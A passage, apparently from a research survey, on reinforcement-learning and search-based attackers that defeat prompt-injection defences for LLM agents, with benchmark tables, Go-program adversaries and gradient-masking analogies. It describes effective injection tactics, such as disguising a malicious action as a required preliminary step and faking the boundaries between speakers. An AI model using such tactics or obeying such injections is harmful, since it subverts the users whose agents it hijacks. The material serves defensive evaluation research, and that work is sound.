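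On a small Gemma model, ACT and BCT both kept the success rate of fixed attacks near 0%, but neither defence was robust to a trained attacker. ACT resisted trained attackers better than BCT on four of the five models. On the fifth, Phi-4-reasoning, BCT was more robust, but the model lost much of its accuracy on ordinary tasks.

Yin and colleagues' results show a similar reversal between the PromptGuard filter and DataFilter, which removes suspicious passages before the model reads them. The better of two fixed attacks succeeded 30% of the time against PromptGuard and 37% against DataFilter, so PromptGuard did slightly better. PISmith succeeded 89% of the time against PromptGuard and 49% against DataFilter.

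Training a separate attacker against each version makes the ranking depend partly on how well each training run went. If the attacker against one defence stops improving early, that defence will look strong. The gap of 20 percentage points on GPT-OSS-20B would be more convincing if it held over several runs with different random starts.

### Go programs against old and new opponents

Researchers have also tested the same methods outside language models, in the board game Go, where there is no dispute about what counts as a success. In 2023, a team led by Tony Wang trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which plays far better than any human. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs can beat the adversary. It lets KataGo form a ring around some of the adversary's stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo fails to notice this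 danger, which human players easily see.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defenses against the ring attack. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added positions from the attack to the program's training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then trained against it. For the third, they built a program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design.

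They tested each defence against known adversaries and against new ones trained to beat it. Each new adversary learned by playing a frozen copy of the defended program, much as the email attacker learns from a copy of the assistant. It also had more access than most attackers have, because it could query the program's network while planning its moves.

| Defence | Wins for known adversaries | Wins for a freshly trained adversary | Attacker's computing as a share of the defender's |
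|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | 0% | 92% | 8% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent | 81% | under 5% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | – |

All three defences had practically solved the problem as measured by the known attacks. Most of the successful new attacks changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it. These differences are slight to a human, and the programs had seen many rings in training, yet they didn't recognise the new ones. One new adversary won 91% of its games with a different kind of attack. It got the program to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rules then stopped the program from recapturing.

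The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because they come from games in which the program looked ahead to different depths. The adversary that won 81% of games after the nine rounds of training did so when the program examined 512 positions per move, already more than it needs to play at a superhuman level. At 4,096 positions, the same adversary won only 4%. But another adversary, which took about a quarter as much computing to train as the program, still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions. The nine rounds had made attacks harder but hadn't prevented them.

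KataGo's developer kept responding to new attacks, and in early 2024 he added positions from two of the new adversaries to the program's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which beat the updated version in 56% of games at 65,536 positions, again with a ring. They conclude that defending a Go program against any fixed attack takes little effort compared with finding the attack. A fixed test can therefore become useless soon after it is published.

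### Reinforcement learning or any kind of adaptation?

The Go adversaries combined trained weights with a search for the best next move. Without the search, the adversary that had won 81% of its games won only 13%. Such results strongly support using attackers that adapt to the defence, but they don't show how much of the attackers' success comes from reinforcement learning.

Random search, which requires no training, was already a strong attack on language models in 2024. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) started from a hand-written template, which they sometimes adapted to the target. A program then changed a suffix at random to raise the probability that the model would begin its reply with a word like "Sure". The search keeps changes that raise this probability, so it needs access to the model's probabilities,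 which Anthropic didn't reveal for its Claude models. The researchers reached a 100% attack success rate on those models by reusing attacks developed on other models or by writing the opening of Claude's reply themselves.

Yin and colleagues found that a search attack did about as well as the learned attacker whenever the defence was weak. They tested seven more defences on Qwen3-4B, again averaging over the 13 benchmarks. Sandwich is short for Prompt Sandwiching, Instructional is a warning to the model to ignore instructions in outside text, and PromptArmor uses another model to find and delete injections.

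| Defence | Better of two fixed attacks | Strategy | PISmith, one attempt | PISmith, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | 92% | 100% |
| Sandwich | 76% | 97% | 91% | 99% |
| Instructional | 83% | 98% | 92% | 99% |
| PromptArmor | 58% | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| DataFilter | 37% | 58% | 49% | 71% |
| PromptGuard | 30% | 92% | 89% | 96% |
| PIGuard | 27% | 79% | 82% | 92% |
| Data Sentinel | 26% | 45% | 52% | 63% |

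Strategy beat a single PISmith attempt on four of the seven defences and tied on PromptArmor. But Strategy had many queries per case, and PISmith was ahead on all seven defences once it had ten attempts. A developer who wants to know whether PromptGuard can be broken would get the same answer from either method, and Strategy needs no training. PISmith led Strategy by 66 percentage points on MetaSecAlign, where successful attacks were hard to find. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared AutoInject with a search run by a language model.

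A learned attacker might do better than a search like PAIR on hard targets because training changes its weights, or because it remembers what worked on earlier cases. PAIR starts from nothing each time. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, attribute the advantage to memory. Their system, PIMiner, never changes any weights. A language model attacks one case after another and keeps notes on what succeeded. After each batch, another model turns the notes into a library of strategies, with an example and the known failures of each. For a new case, PIMiner picks up to three strategies that seem to fit and revises its attack over at most ten attempts.

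On InjecAgent, PIMiner broke every case within ten attempts on all three OpenAI models tested, as PISmith had. On AgentDojo, the results were mixed.

| Target | PISmith, ten attempts | PIMiner, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-5-nano | 38% | 53% |

PIMiner's only lead over PISmith was on GPT-5-nano, where it broke 53% of cases to PISmith's 38%. Wang and colleagues ran PIMiner on only 30 cases per benchmark and copied PISmith's figures from Yin and colleagues' paper, which used a larger test set. With 30 cases, a measured 53% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 71%. The 38% is for PISmith trained on narrow data. With broader training data, PISmith broke 75% of cases on GPT-5-nano within ten attempts, which removes PIMiner's lead.

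The two attackers also used very different models. PIMiner wrote its attacks with Claude Opus 4.7, one of the most capable models of spring 2026, while PISmith used a model with 4 billion parameters. A good part of PIMiner's success may therefore come from Opus rather than from the library. To test the library without Opus writing the attacks, Wang and colleagues gave the finished library to PAIR, which used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. On 21 test cases with GPT-4o-mini as the target, PAIR's successes rose from three to 11. Written notes can evidently substitute in part for trained weights, although it took Opus to compile these notes.

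PIMiner's advantage is its low cost when the target is an expensive commercial model. It built its library with at most 1,600 attempts on four such models, for about $20 in fees. Training by reinforcement learning takes 10,000 queries or more, which Wang and colleagues estimate would cost over $100 for a model like GPT-5. The $20 excludes the cost of running Opus, because they assume the tester already has a subscription. PIMiner can also reuse its library to attack a new model, while PISmith trains a new attacker for each target. OpenAI's GPT-Red, another learned attacker, trains against many defended systems at once to avoid this, but Wang and colleagues say its training costs about as much as fine-tuning a leading model.

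The comparisons so far gave different attackers different amounts of compute. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) gave four attackers the same amount, including any used for training.

- Climbing the Hill trains an attacker by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust targets.
- PIMiner uses its library of strategies.
- AutoDojo has a language model improve existing attacks.
- AutoPI, their own method, needs no training. In one version, a language model writes an injection for each of 132 known techniques and reworks the ones that fail. A simpler version only reworks AgentDojo's standard fixed attack, using another model's diagnosis of why each attempt failed.

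*PIPETTE* (2026) describes RL-Hammer and PISmith as the best attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Damianakis and Psounis chose Climbing the Hill instead because its published results match or exceed those of the older methods.

On AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-35B as the target, Climbing the Hill, which uses reinforcement learning, had the highest success rate at equal cost, even with its training counted. The simpler version of AutoPI came second, ahead of PIMiner. But AutoPI broke more than 70% of cases on AgentDojo without any training, while the fixed attack it starts from broke 10.4% by itself. An attacker that only responds to feedback over hundreds of attempts could therefore get most of the improvement over a fixed suite.

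The order changed on Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust target in the study, where AutoPI's success rate was 20% to 50% higher than the other attackers'. The test had only 97 cases, and because each attacker made as many attempts as time and money allowed, the result doesn't show which would win with equal resources. On IPI Arena, a benchmark that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use in their reports, AutoPI came within two cases of both Climbing the Hill and PIMiner, out of 41.

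Damianakis and Psounis left out the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because hundreds of attempts per case with four attackers would have exceeded their budget. In Yin and colleagues' tests, the gap between learned attackers and searches was widest on hard targets, though Haiku 5.5 doesn't fit that pattern. Extending either result to the most robust models now in use would be a guess.

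Knowing which technique to try can matter more than the method of optimisation. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test by Google in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of cases over 150 attempts. When Google restricted the attacker to a single technique, which fakes the boundaries between speakers in a conversation, the model withstood it in 36%. The unrestricted attacker could also use that technique but evidently didn't exploit it fully. People have often given attackers this kind of direction, and in Nasr and colleagues' competition they found attacks that a search had missed.

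AI systems are beginning to invent some of the attacks too. *Claudini (2026)* gave coding agents more than 30 existing attack algorithms, their results, and a program that scored new algorithms under a fixed computing budget. The agents wrote, tested and repeatedly improved new algorithms for attacking GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model. The best one succeeded up to 80% of the time on held-out requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while no existing algorithm exceeded 50%. Other algorithms the agents had developed on unrelated models also produced prompt injections that worked against MetaSecAlign 70B.

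The agents adapted the search procedure rather than individual attacks or an attacker's weights. In 2023, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues had left inventing such procedures to people because they considered it intractable to automate. The new algorithms need white-box access, so their scores can't be compared with those of PISmith or AutoPI. The developer of the email assistant could run them if the assistant used an open-weight model, but a stranger who can only send email would have to develop an attack on another model and hope that it works on the assistant too.

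## Why a failed attack does not show that a defence is strong

Suppose two developers each train an attacker against their own email assistant, and each attacker makes 15,000 attempts. The first assistant has a perfect defence, while the second has a weakness that only one in 100,000 of the untrained attacker's emails would exploit. The first developer will see no successful attacks. The second has an 86% chance of also seeing none, in which case both will report an attack success rate of 0%.

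### The cold start

The second developer's attacker is stuck in a cold start, where every early attempt fails and leaves it nothing to learn from. GRPO compares the attempts within a group, so a group is only useful if it contains both a success and a failure. If each of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $s$, they all fail with probability $(1-s)^K$ and all succeed with probability $s^K$. The probability of a useful group is therefore

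$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K.$$

For groups of eight, this gives the following.

| Success rate per attempt | Useful groups | Average wait for a useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 1 group |
| 0.05 | 34% | 3 groups |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 125 groups |
| 0.00001 | 0.008% | 12,500 groups |

*ThinkPrior* (2026), a paper on training models on mathematics problems, uses the same probability to measure how much a model can learn from a problem. The squared advantages in a mixed group always sum to $K$, however many attempts succeeded. By that measure, every mixed group carries the same amount of signal, so the signal from a problem depends on how often it produces a mixed group.

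Larger groups don't solve the problem. When $s$ is small, the formula is close to $Ks$, so doubling the group size doubles both the chance that a group is useful and the number of attempts it takes. The attacker is therefore a random tester until its first success, which takes about $1/s$ attempts whatever the group size.

### Remedies that still need a success

Wen and colleagues ran into this problem when they built RL-Hammer. Plain GRPO reached an attack success rate of about 60% against Llama 3.1 8B, which had no defence, but stayed near zero against defended and commercial models even after long training. Training on Llama first and then switching to the harder target didn't help, because by then the attacker had specialised in beating Llama. But partway through the Llama training, some of its attacks had also worked on the harder model.

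RL-Hammer therefore tries each attack on both an easy and a hard target during training, and the reward is the fraction of the two that it breaks (0, ½ or 1). If the hard target blocks all eight attempts, the attacker can still learn from their different results on the easy one. An attack that breaks both gets twice the reward of one that breaks only the easy target. Wen and colleagues trained an attacker against both GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and it succeeded against GPT-5 72% of the time. An attacker trained with GPT-5-mini but without GPT-5 never succeeded against GPT-5.

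PISmith, the attacker from Yin and colleagues, uses a single target and changes the training algorithm in two ways. Its reward for variety, the exploration bonus, is largest when successes are scarce. The algorithm also gives rare successes extra weight. With $\bar r$ for the share of attempts that succeed, it multiplies the advantage of each success by

$$1+4\cdot\frac{0.5-\bar r}{0.5}$$

whenever $\bar r$ is below one half. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the factor is 4, and the advantage of the success rises from 2.65 to 10.6.

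Yin and colleagues switched these changes off separately and measured the average single-attempt success rate against MetaSecAlign 8B on their 13 benchmarks.

| Version of the attacker | ASR@1 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 5% |
| Extra weight only | 9% |
| Exploration bonus only | 57% |
| Both | 87% |

The extra weight added only 4 percentage points by itself, because there were few successes to weight, but it added 30 when the exploration bonus was already in use. The defence was the same in all four tests, so the low scores were due to the attackers.

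Neither change can produce a first success. The extra weight has no effect until an attack succeeds. The exploration bonus still updates the attacker's weights before then, but nothing directs those updates towards attacks that work.

### Training on a series of targets

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, showed how misleading a result of zero can be. They again used Qwen3-4B as the attacker, this time against two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra. The attacker trained on the GitHub tasks in AgentDyn and then made ten attempts at each of the benchmark's 560 cases.

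PISmith didn't succeed once in 5,600 attempts when trained directly against Luna or Terra, and neither did RL-Hammer, which had an easy second target to help it. By the rule of three, these attackers' success rates are below about 0.05%, but that limit doesn't apply to other attackers.

Yin, Jin and colleagues then trained the attacker against a series of increasingly robust targets, starting each stage with the attacker from the stage before. They kept PISmith's algorithm, the instructions and the training tasks the same.

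| Tested against | Training | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | PISmith, directly | 0% | 0% |
| Luna | RL-Hammer | 0% | 0% |
| Luna | GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Luna | GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| Luna | GPT-5-nano, Luna, then Terra | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Terra | PISmith, directly | 0% | 0% |
| Terra | RL-Hammer | 0% | 0% |
| Terra | GPT-5-nano, then Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
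| Terra | GPT-5-nano, Luna, then Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

The 560 cases include the GitHub tasks used in training. Against Terra, the best attacker broke 58% of the GitHub cases, and 45% and 32% of the cases in the two areas it hadn't trained on, so memorisation doesn't explain the results.

The choice of first target, rather than extra training, explains the difference in the attackers' success against Luna. Both attackers trained in two stages, but the one that started on GPT-4o-mini reached a success rate of 1.4%, while the one that started on GPT-5-nano reached 87.5%.

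One GitHub task in the paper suggests why. The attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini wrote a blunt command, in capitals, that cancelled the user's request. Robust models have learned to reject commands that openly contradict the user. The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano kept the user's request and presented the malicious action as a step that had to come first. Training on Luna and Terra refined this approach and removed most of the threats and pressure. The researchers had told the attacker to write authoritative, urgent text that overrides the user's task, which is close to the style that failed. Better instructions might have made the cold start less severe.

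A tester can check in advance, with little compute, whether a training stage can work by freezing the current attacker and trying it on the next target. Yin, Jin and colleagues did this on Terra with 180 training tasks and ten attempts at each. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed all 1,800 times. The attacker also trained on Luna succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, which is poor for an attack but was enough to start learning. Its successes came from only 11 of the 180 tasks, so about 6% of the groups of ten attempts contained a success. That is about a third of what the formula gives if every task has the same 1.9% success rate. An average success rate can therefore overstate how much an attacker has to learn from.

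The same pattern appears outside security. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a small model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model's success rate started at zero and stayed there under plain reinforcement learning and under three methods designed to give more detailed feedback or encourage varied answers. When the researchers mixed in graphs with five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the large ones too.

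Very easy graphs didn't help. With only two branches to search, the model learned to check two and stop. With very short branches, it learned to look the answer up without searching. Like the blunt commands that worked on GPT-4o-mini, both habits earned rewards on the easy version and were useless on the hard one. Training on a mix of all the sizes did work, and it doesn't require knowing in advance which size will help. A tester might likewise train an attacker on several targets of different strength at once, as Wen and colleagues did for GPT-5.

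More detailed feedback on failed attempts does not always help either. In one of Prakash and Buvanesh's experiments, a helper model gave informative scores to more than half of the intermediate steps, but the model being trained still never solved the hard graphs. The researchers suspect that the helper's way of solving the task was too different from the model's own. The comparison score in AutoInject, from Chen and colleagues, carries a similar risk.

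### What the trained attacker did to other models

Yin, Jin and colleagues next took the attacker that had finished training against Terra and tested it on six models it had never trained against. They compared it with AgentDyn's fixed attack and with the same Qwen attacker before training.

| Target | Fixed attack, ASR@1 | Untrained attacker, ASR@10 | Trained attacker, ASR@1 | Trained attacker, ASR@10 |
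|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0% | 0% | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0% | 0.2% | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 0% | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0% | 0% | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0% | 0% | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | 3.6% | 0% | 49.0% | 87.1% |

The fixed attack scored 0% on five of the six models, including DeepSeek's and Google's. The trained attacker broke DeepSeek's model in almost every case and Google's in about a fifth, a difference that the fixed attack's results did not show.

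This attacker transferred to other models much better than some earlier attackers, such as the RL-Hammer attacker that beat GPT-4o but never succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This may be because tactics that beat a very robust model work on more of the others. Wen and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation, since their attacker trained against GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time against GPT-4o but 6% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

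The lower figures in the table aren't reliable measures of strength. When Yin, Jin and colleagues continued training their attacker against Muse Spark 1.2, a Meta model, its ASR@10 rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. The resulting attacker also succeeded in 73.9% of cases on version 1.3, although Meta had reported that this version resists prompt injection better.

The researchers couldn't afford to train an attacker against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in its family, so its robustness to such an attacker is unknown. The attacker that had finished training on Terra broke 7.3% of cases on Sol within ten attempts. On the GitHub tasks alone, 7.9% of attempts succeeded. On the same tasks, the attacker trained on Terra started at 1.9% and later reached 45.0%, so further training on Sol would at least have had successes to learn from.

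### Gradient masking in image classifiers

Researchers who attack image classifiers call a similar problem gradient masking. The seven ICLR 2018 defences that made the gradient useless are examples of it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out that such defences exploit weaknesses in some attacks without removing the pictures that fool the classifier.

For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before the picture reaches the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction to follow. But a slightly larger change, still too small for a person to notice, can push many pixels to the next level and change the classifier's answer.

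Athalye and colleagues got past steps of this kind by ignoring them when they computed the gradient. With $g$ for the rounding step and $f$ for the classifier, they used

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

The approximation works because the rounded picture $g(x)$ is close to the original $x$. Other defences altered each picture at random, which made any single gradient misleading, so the researchers averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

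In a cold start, too, an attack lacks the signal it needs even though the weakness remains. But whether a cold start happens depends on the attacker as well as the defence. Luna gave an untrained attacker nothing to learn from, but gave plenty to one that had trained on GPT-5-nano. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) notes that defences can mask gradients unintentionally. A developer could likewise cause a cold start by accident, by training a model to reject the blunt commands that small attackers tend to write.

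Athalye and colleagues listed results that should not occur when an attack is working properly. A one-step attack should not beat a many-step one, and an attack without access to the gradient should not beat one that has it. Random sampling should not find failures that the gradient attack misses. Allowing larger changes to the picture should raise the success rate, and with no limit on the changes it should reach 100%. Similar checks can show whether a learned attacker's failure is evidence about the defence.

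### Checks on a result of zero

As with a fixed suite, the tester can first run the same attack on the undefended system, which can also expose a bug in the code. Running it on a second defence can serve a similar purpose. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on explanations of its own failures under attack. RL-Hammer succeeded less than 20% of the time against their model and more than 60% against MetaSecAlign, so their version of the attack worked. The attack may still have got stuck on their defence. Outsiders have no undefended version of a model like Luna to test, because its resistance is part of its training.

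An attack can also fail because the assistant is unable to carry out the attacker's task. Wen and colleagues gave AgentDojo's malicious instructions to two models as if they came from the user, which should be about as easy as an attack can get. GPT-4o completed 63% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%. RL-Hammer's success rates of 51% against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude look much higher when compared with those figures than with 100%. Part of Claude's apparent resistance came from failing at tasks it had accepted, and a more capable version might lose that protection.

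Another check is to give the attacker more attempts, more training or more varied training tasks. If its success rate is still climbing, the test stopped too early. A rate that has levelled off well above zero is better evidence, though the attacker may have settled on a mediocre tactic. A rate that stays at zero is uninformative, because a cold start gives the same result. If one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, a developer who doubles the training from 15,000 attempts to 30,000 still has a 74% chance of seeing no successes.

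The tester should also run simpler attacks. If a fixed attack succeeds where the learned attacker fails, the learned attacker has missed an attack that works. On the Qwen model with SecOPD, the fixed attack worked 3.6% of the time and the untrained attacker never succeeded. Training would therefore have begun with no successes to learn from, even though working attacks were publicly available.

The most direct check is the training record, which shows whether the reward ever rose above zero and how many groups contained both a success and a failure. For an attacker trained on two targets, the tester needs separate figures for the defended target, because RL-Hammer's combined reward can climb to ½ while that target blocks every attack. Similarly, when Prakash and Buvanesh mixed very easy and hard graphs in equal numbers, the reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model had learned to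 solve only the easy ones.

Testing with an attacker trained on both GPT-5-nano and Luna may have been the only check to show that Luna was vulnerable. PISmith's algorithm worked well on weaker models, so the attack wasn't broken. Simpler attacks also failed on Luna, at least on AgentDojo, where the fixed attack and the untrained attacker both scored 0%. The attacker trained on both models broke 72.5% of the same cases within ten attempts. Without it, a tester could only have noticed that the reward had stayed at zero and called the result inconclusive.

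Passing every check doesn't prove that a defence is strong. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list of checks might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat passing it as proof. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) then presented a defence that passed all five checks, even though its apparent robustness came mainly from masked gradients.

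The defence SecOPD is a similar example for learned attackers. In Peng and colleagues' tests, PISmith broke nearly every case without SecOPD and 9.0% with it, so the attack worked and its success rate was not stuck at zero. The attacker from *Climbing the Hill* broke 87.1% of cases with SecOPD in place, though it had never trained against that defence. The two tests used different tasks, which may explain some of the gap, but the 9.0% was a poor guide to what a better-prepared attacker could do.

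## How learned attackers repeat themselves, and what that does to defences trained on them

A learned attacker can also mislead a developer when it succeeds. Suppose the attacker trained against the email assistant now gets the security code 99% of the time. The developer collects its emails, trains the assistant to resist them, and sees the attack success rate fall to 2%. If nearly all the emails used the same trick, the training may have fixed one weakness and left the others in place.

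Researchers use the term mode collapse for this narrowing to a few repeated tricks. It happens because the reward depends on success and not on novelty, so the thousandth fake office notice scores as high as the first. An attacker with two tactics that always work gets the same reward from any mixture of them, so training does not push it to keep both.

Training doesn't leave the mixture alone, either. Say that 2% of the untrained attacker's emails are fake office notices, 1% are fake error messages, and the other 97% never work. Give each of these three kinds a score $\theta$, and let the attacker write it with a probability $\pi$ proportional to $e^\theta$. Within a group, GRPO gives every success the same advantage, whichever tactic it used. But office notices come up twice as often, so their score rises twice as fast. With $A$ for office notices and $B$ for error messages, and averaging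 over chance,

$$\frac{d\theta_A}{d\theta_B}=\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B}.$$

As office notices become more common, this ratio grows and their lead widens faster. By the time 99% of the emails succeed, 97% are office notices and 2% are error messages. Office notices started with a lead of two to one and now lead by about fifty to one, although both tactics work every time. Real attackers don't keep a separate score for each tactic, so the exact figures are only an illustration.

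In theory, a penalty for drifting from the starting model prevents this. The ideal attacker under that penalty multiplies the probabilities of both tactics by the same factor, so their ratio stays at two to one. But neither RL-Hammer nor PISmith uses that penalty in full.

If the developer now trains the assistant to ignore fake office notices, this attacker's success rate drops to about 2%. The remaining successes are the error messages, which still work every time. Mode collapse does no harm if the developer only wants to know whether a defence can be broken, since one reliable attack is enough to show that. It matters when the developer wants a list of weaknesses to fix or examples to train on.

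### Paying attackers for variety

The trade-off between success and variety appeared in some of the earliest learned attackers. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues had a language model with no training as an attacker write half a million questions for a chatbot, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. After reinforcement learning with a weak penalty for drifting from the original model, over 40% of its questions did. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues write that an attacker trained this way overfits to the reward and repeats nearly identical attacks.

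One remedy is to reward variety too. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), Casper and colleagues rewarded an attacker when the prompts in a batch differed from one another. Without that part of the reward, the attacker converged on a very narrow set of prompts. One of its prompts for GPT-2-xl, an old and small model, was little more than the words "would you" repeated. In a method they called curiosity-driven red-teaming, Hong and colleagues (2024) compared new attacks with earlier batches as well.

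Beutel and colleagues, at OpenAI, divided the work. A language model first lists many different goals and writes a separate question for the judge about each, such as whether the reply gives instructions for a particular crime. The attacker then makes several attempts at one goal in a row. From the second attempt on, its reward includes

$$R_{\text{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\,\text{sim}(p_t,p_T),$$

where $p_T$ is the new attack, $p_t$ is an earlier one, and sim measures how alike they are in style, with the influence of the goal removed. Because of the maximum, a new attack has to differ from the most similar earlier one, not just from the average. The researchers multiply this by the reward for success, so a novel attack that fails earns very little, and so does a successful copy.

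They tested the method on jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo. In the table, a diversity score of 0 means that the attacks are practically identical.

| Attacker | Diversity | Diversity of style | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Separate goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Separate goals and a reward for new styles | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

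Beutel and colleagues' full method succeeded 17 percentage points less often than plain reinforcement learning but regained much of the variety in style. The curiosity reward did worse on both success and variety, but its success rate varied enormously across three training runs. Its diversity score also overstated the variety of its attacks, which looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

Only 3% of the full method's attacks achieved the goal they were given, because the attacker mostly aimed for whatever a general moderation filter would flag. The style reward compares an attack only with earlier attempts at the same goal, so an attacker could earn it by using the same few styles for every goal.

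*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) reports that adding a novelty reward to reinforcement learning failed to balance variety and success. It reports better results with a GFlowNet, a model trained to produce each text with a probability proportional to its reward. Under that objective, a tactic doesn't disappear just because another one works equally well. Few attacks succeeded against safety-trained targets, so the method needed a second stage that trained the attacker on successful prompts it had already collected.

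Attackers can also earn a diversity reward without becoming more diverse. Wen and colleagues rewarded RL-Hammer for attacks that differed in wording or in their embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning). According to *PIPETTE*, they reported that the attacker earned this reward by changing capitalisation and phrasing, or by adding irrelevant text at the start, while it kept using the same tactic. Beutel and colleagues had seen similar padding and penalised long attacks to discourage it. In both cases the reward compared texts, but developers care about tactics, and one tactic can produce many different texts.

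Damianakis and Psounis observe that most prompt injection attackers aim to succeed with few queries and do not explicitly optimise for diversity. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking how the attacks are distributed as well as how often they succeed.

### More successful attacks, but not a stronger defence

Developers often train a model on attacks that have succeeded against it. In *PIPETTE*, Lipeng He and colleagues tested whether a more successful attacker provides better training data. They ran two attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B on AgentDyn's 560 cases and saved every attack that worked. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the cases and produced 7,132 successful attacks, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

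The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 cases from AgentDojo. They used three attacks that neither copy had been trained on: a fixed attack that imitates the format of a conversation, TAP, and the search attack from Nasr and colleagues. Each copy's score is the number of cases in which the most successful of the three attacks worked. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, and with supervised training, in which the model learns to respond to a poisoned input as it did to the clean version. The last column shows the results for a third attacker, which they built to find more varied attacks.

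| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

Training on PISmith's larger collection left the model easier to hijack in three of the four setups. The gap is widest in the top row, where 19 cases against 11 is a difference of 20 percentage points. Treating the two results as independent samples, the standard error of that difference is

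$$\sqrt{\frac{0.475\times0.525}{40}+\frac{0.275\times0.725}{40}}\approx0.106,$$

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 41 points. If the two copies were equally vulnerable, a gap this large in either direction would turn up about one time in ten.

The samples aren't independent, because both copies faced the same 40 cases. If one copy's 19 broken cases include all 11 of the other's, the copies disagree on eight cases, all in the same direction, and chance would produce that less than 1% of the time. If they have no broken cases in common, chance would produce a gap this large about 20% of the time. Neither percentage accounts for chance in training, which could have gone differently on another run.

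In the other three setups, the gap is only one or two cases. Getting the same result in three of the four setups adds little evidence, since four coin tosses give at least three heads 31% of the time. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a bigger collection makes a better defence, but the claim that it makes a worse one depends mostly on the top row. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the 40 cases were ones that simple attacks had already broken on the undefended Qwen model. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often attacks would succeed on AgentDojo as a whole.

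The supervised versions look more robust but are less useful. Llama completed 40% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks before training and about 16% after supervised training on either RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks. An assistant that gives up on most tasks has fewer chances to carry out an injection.

To test whether repetition had weakened the defence, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the assistant, and condensed the descriptions into 32 recurring tactics. Another language model rated, from 0 to 1, how well those tactics explained the unseen fixed attack. They recalculated the score every 25 training steps, using all the attacks found so far. For Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, while PISmith's stopped improving after the first 50 steps. PISmith kept finding attacks that worked, but by this measure they added no useful tactics.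 The researchers haven't checked the ratings against human judgement, and they don't claim that poor coverage is the only cause of the weaker defence.

Their own attacker earns an extra reward of

$$r_{\text{cov}}=r_{\text{attack}}\times(1-\text{ES}),$$

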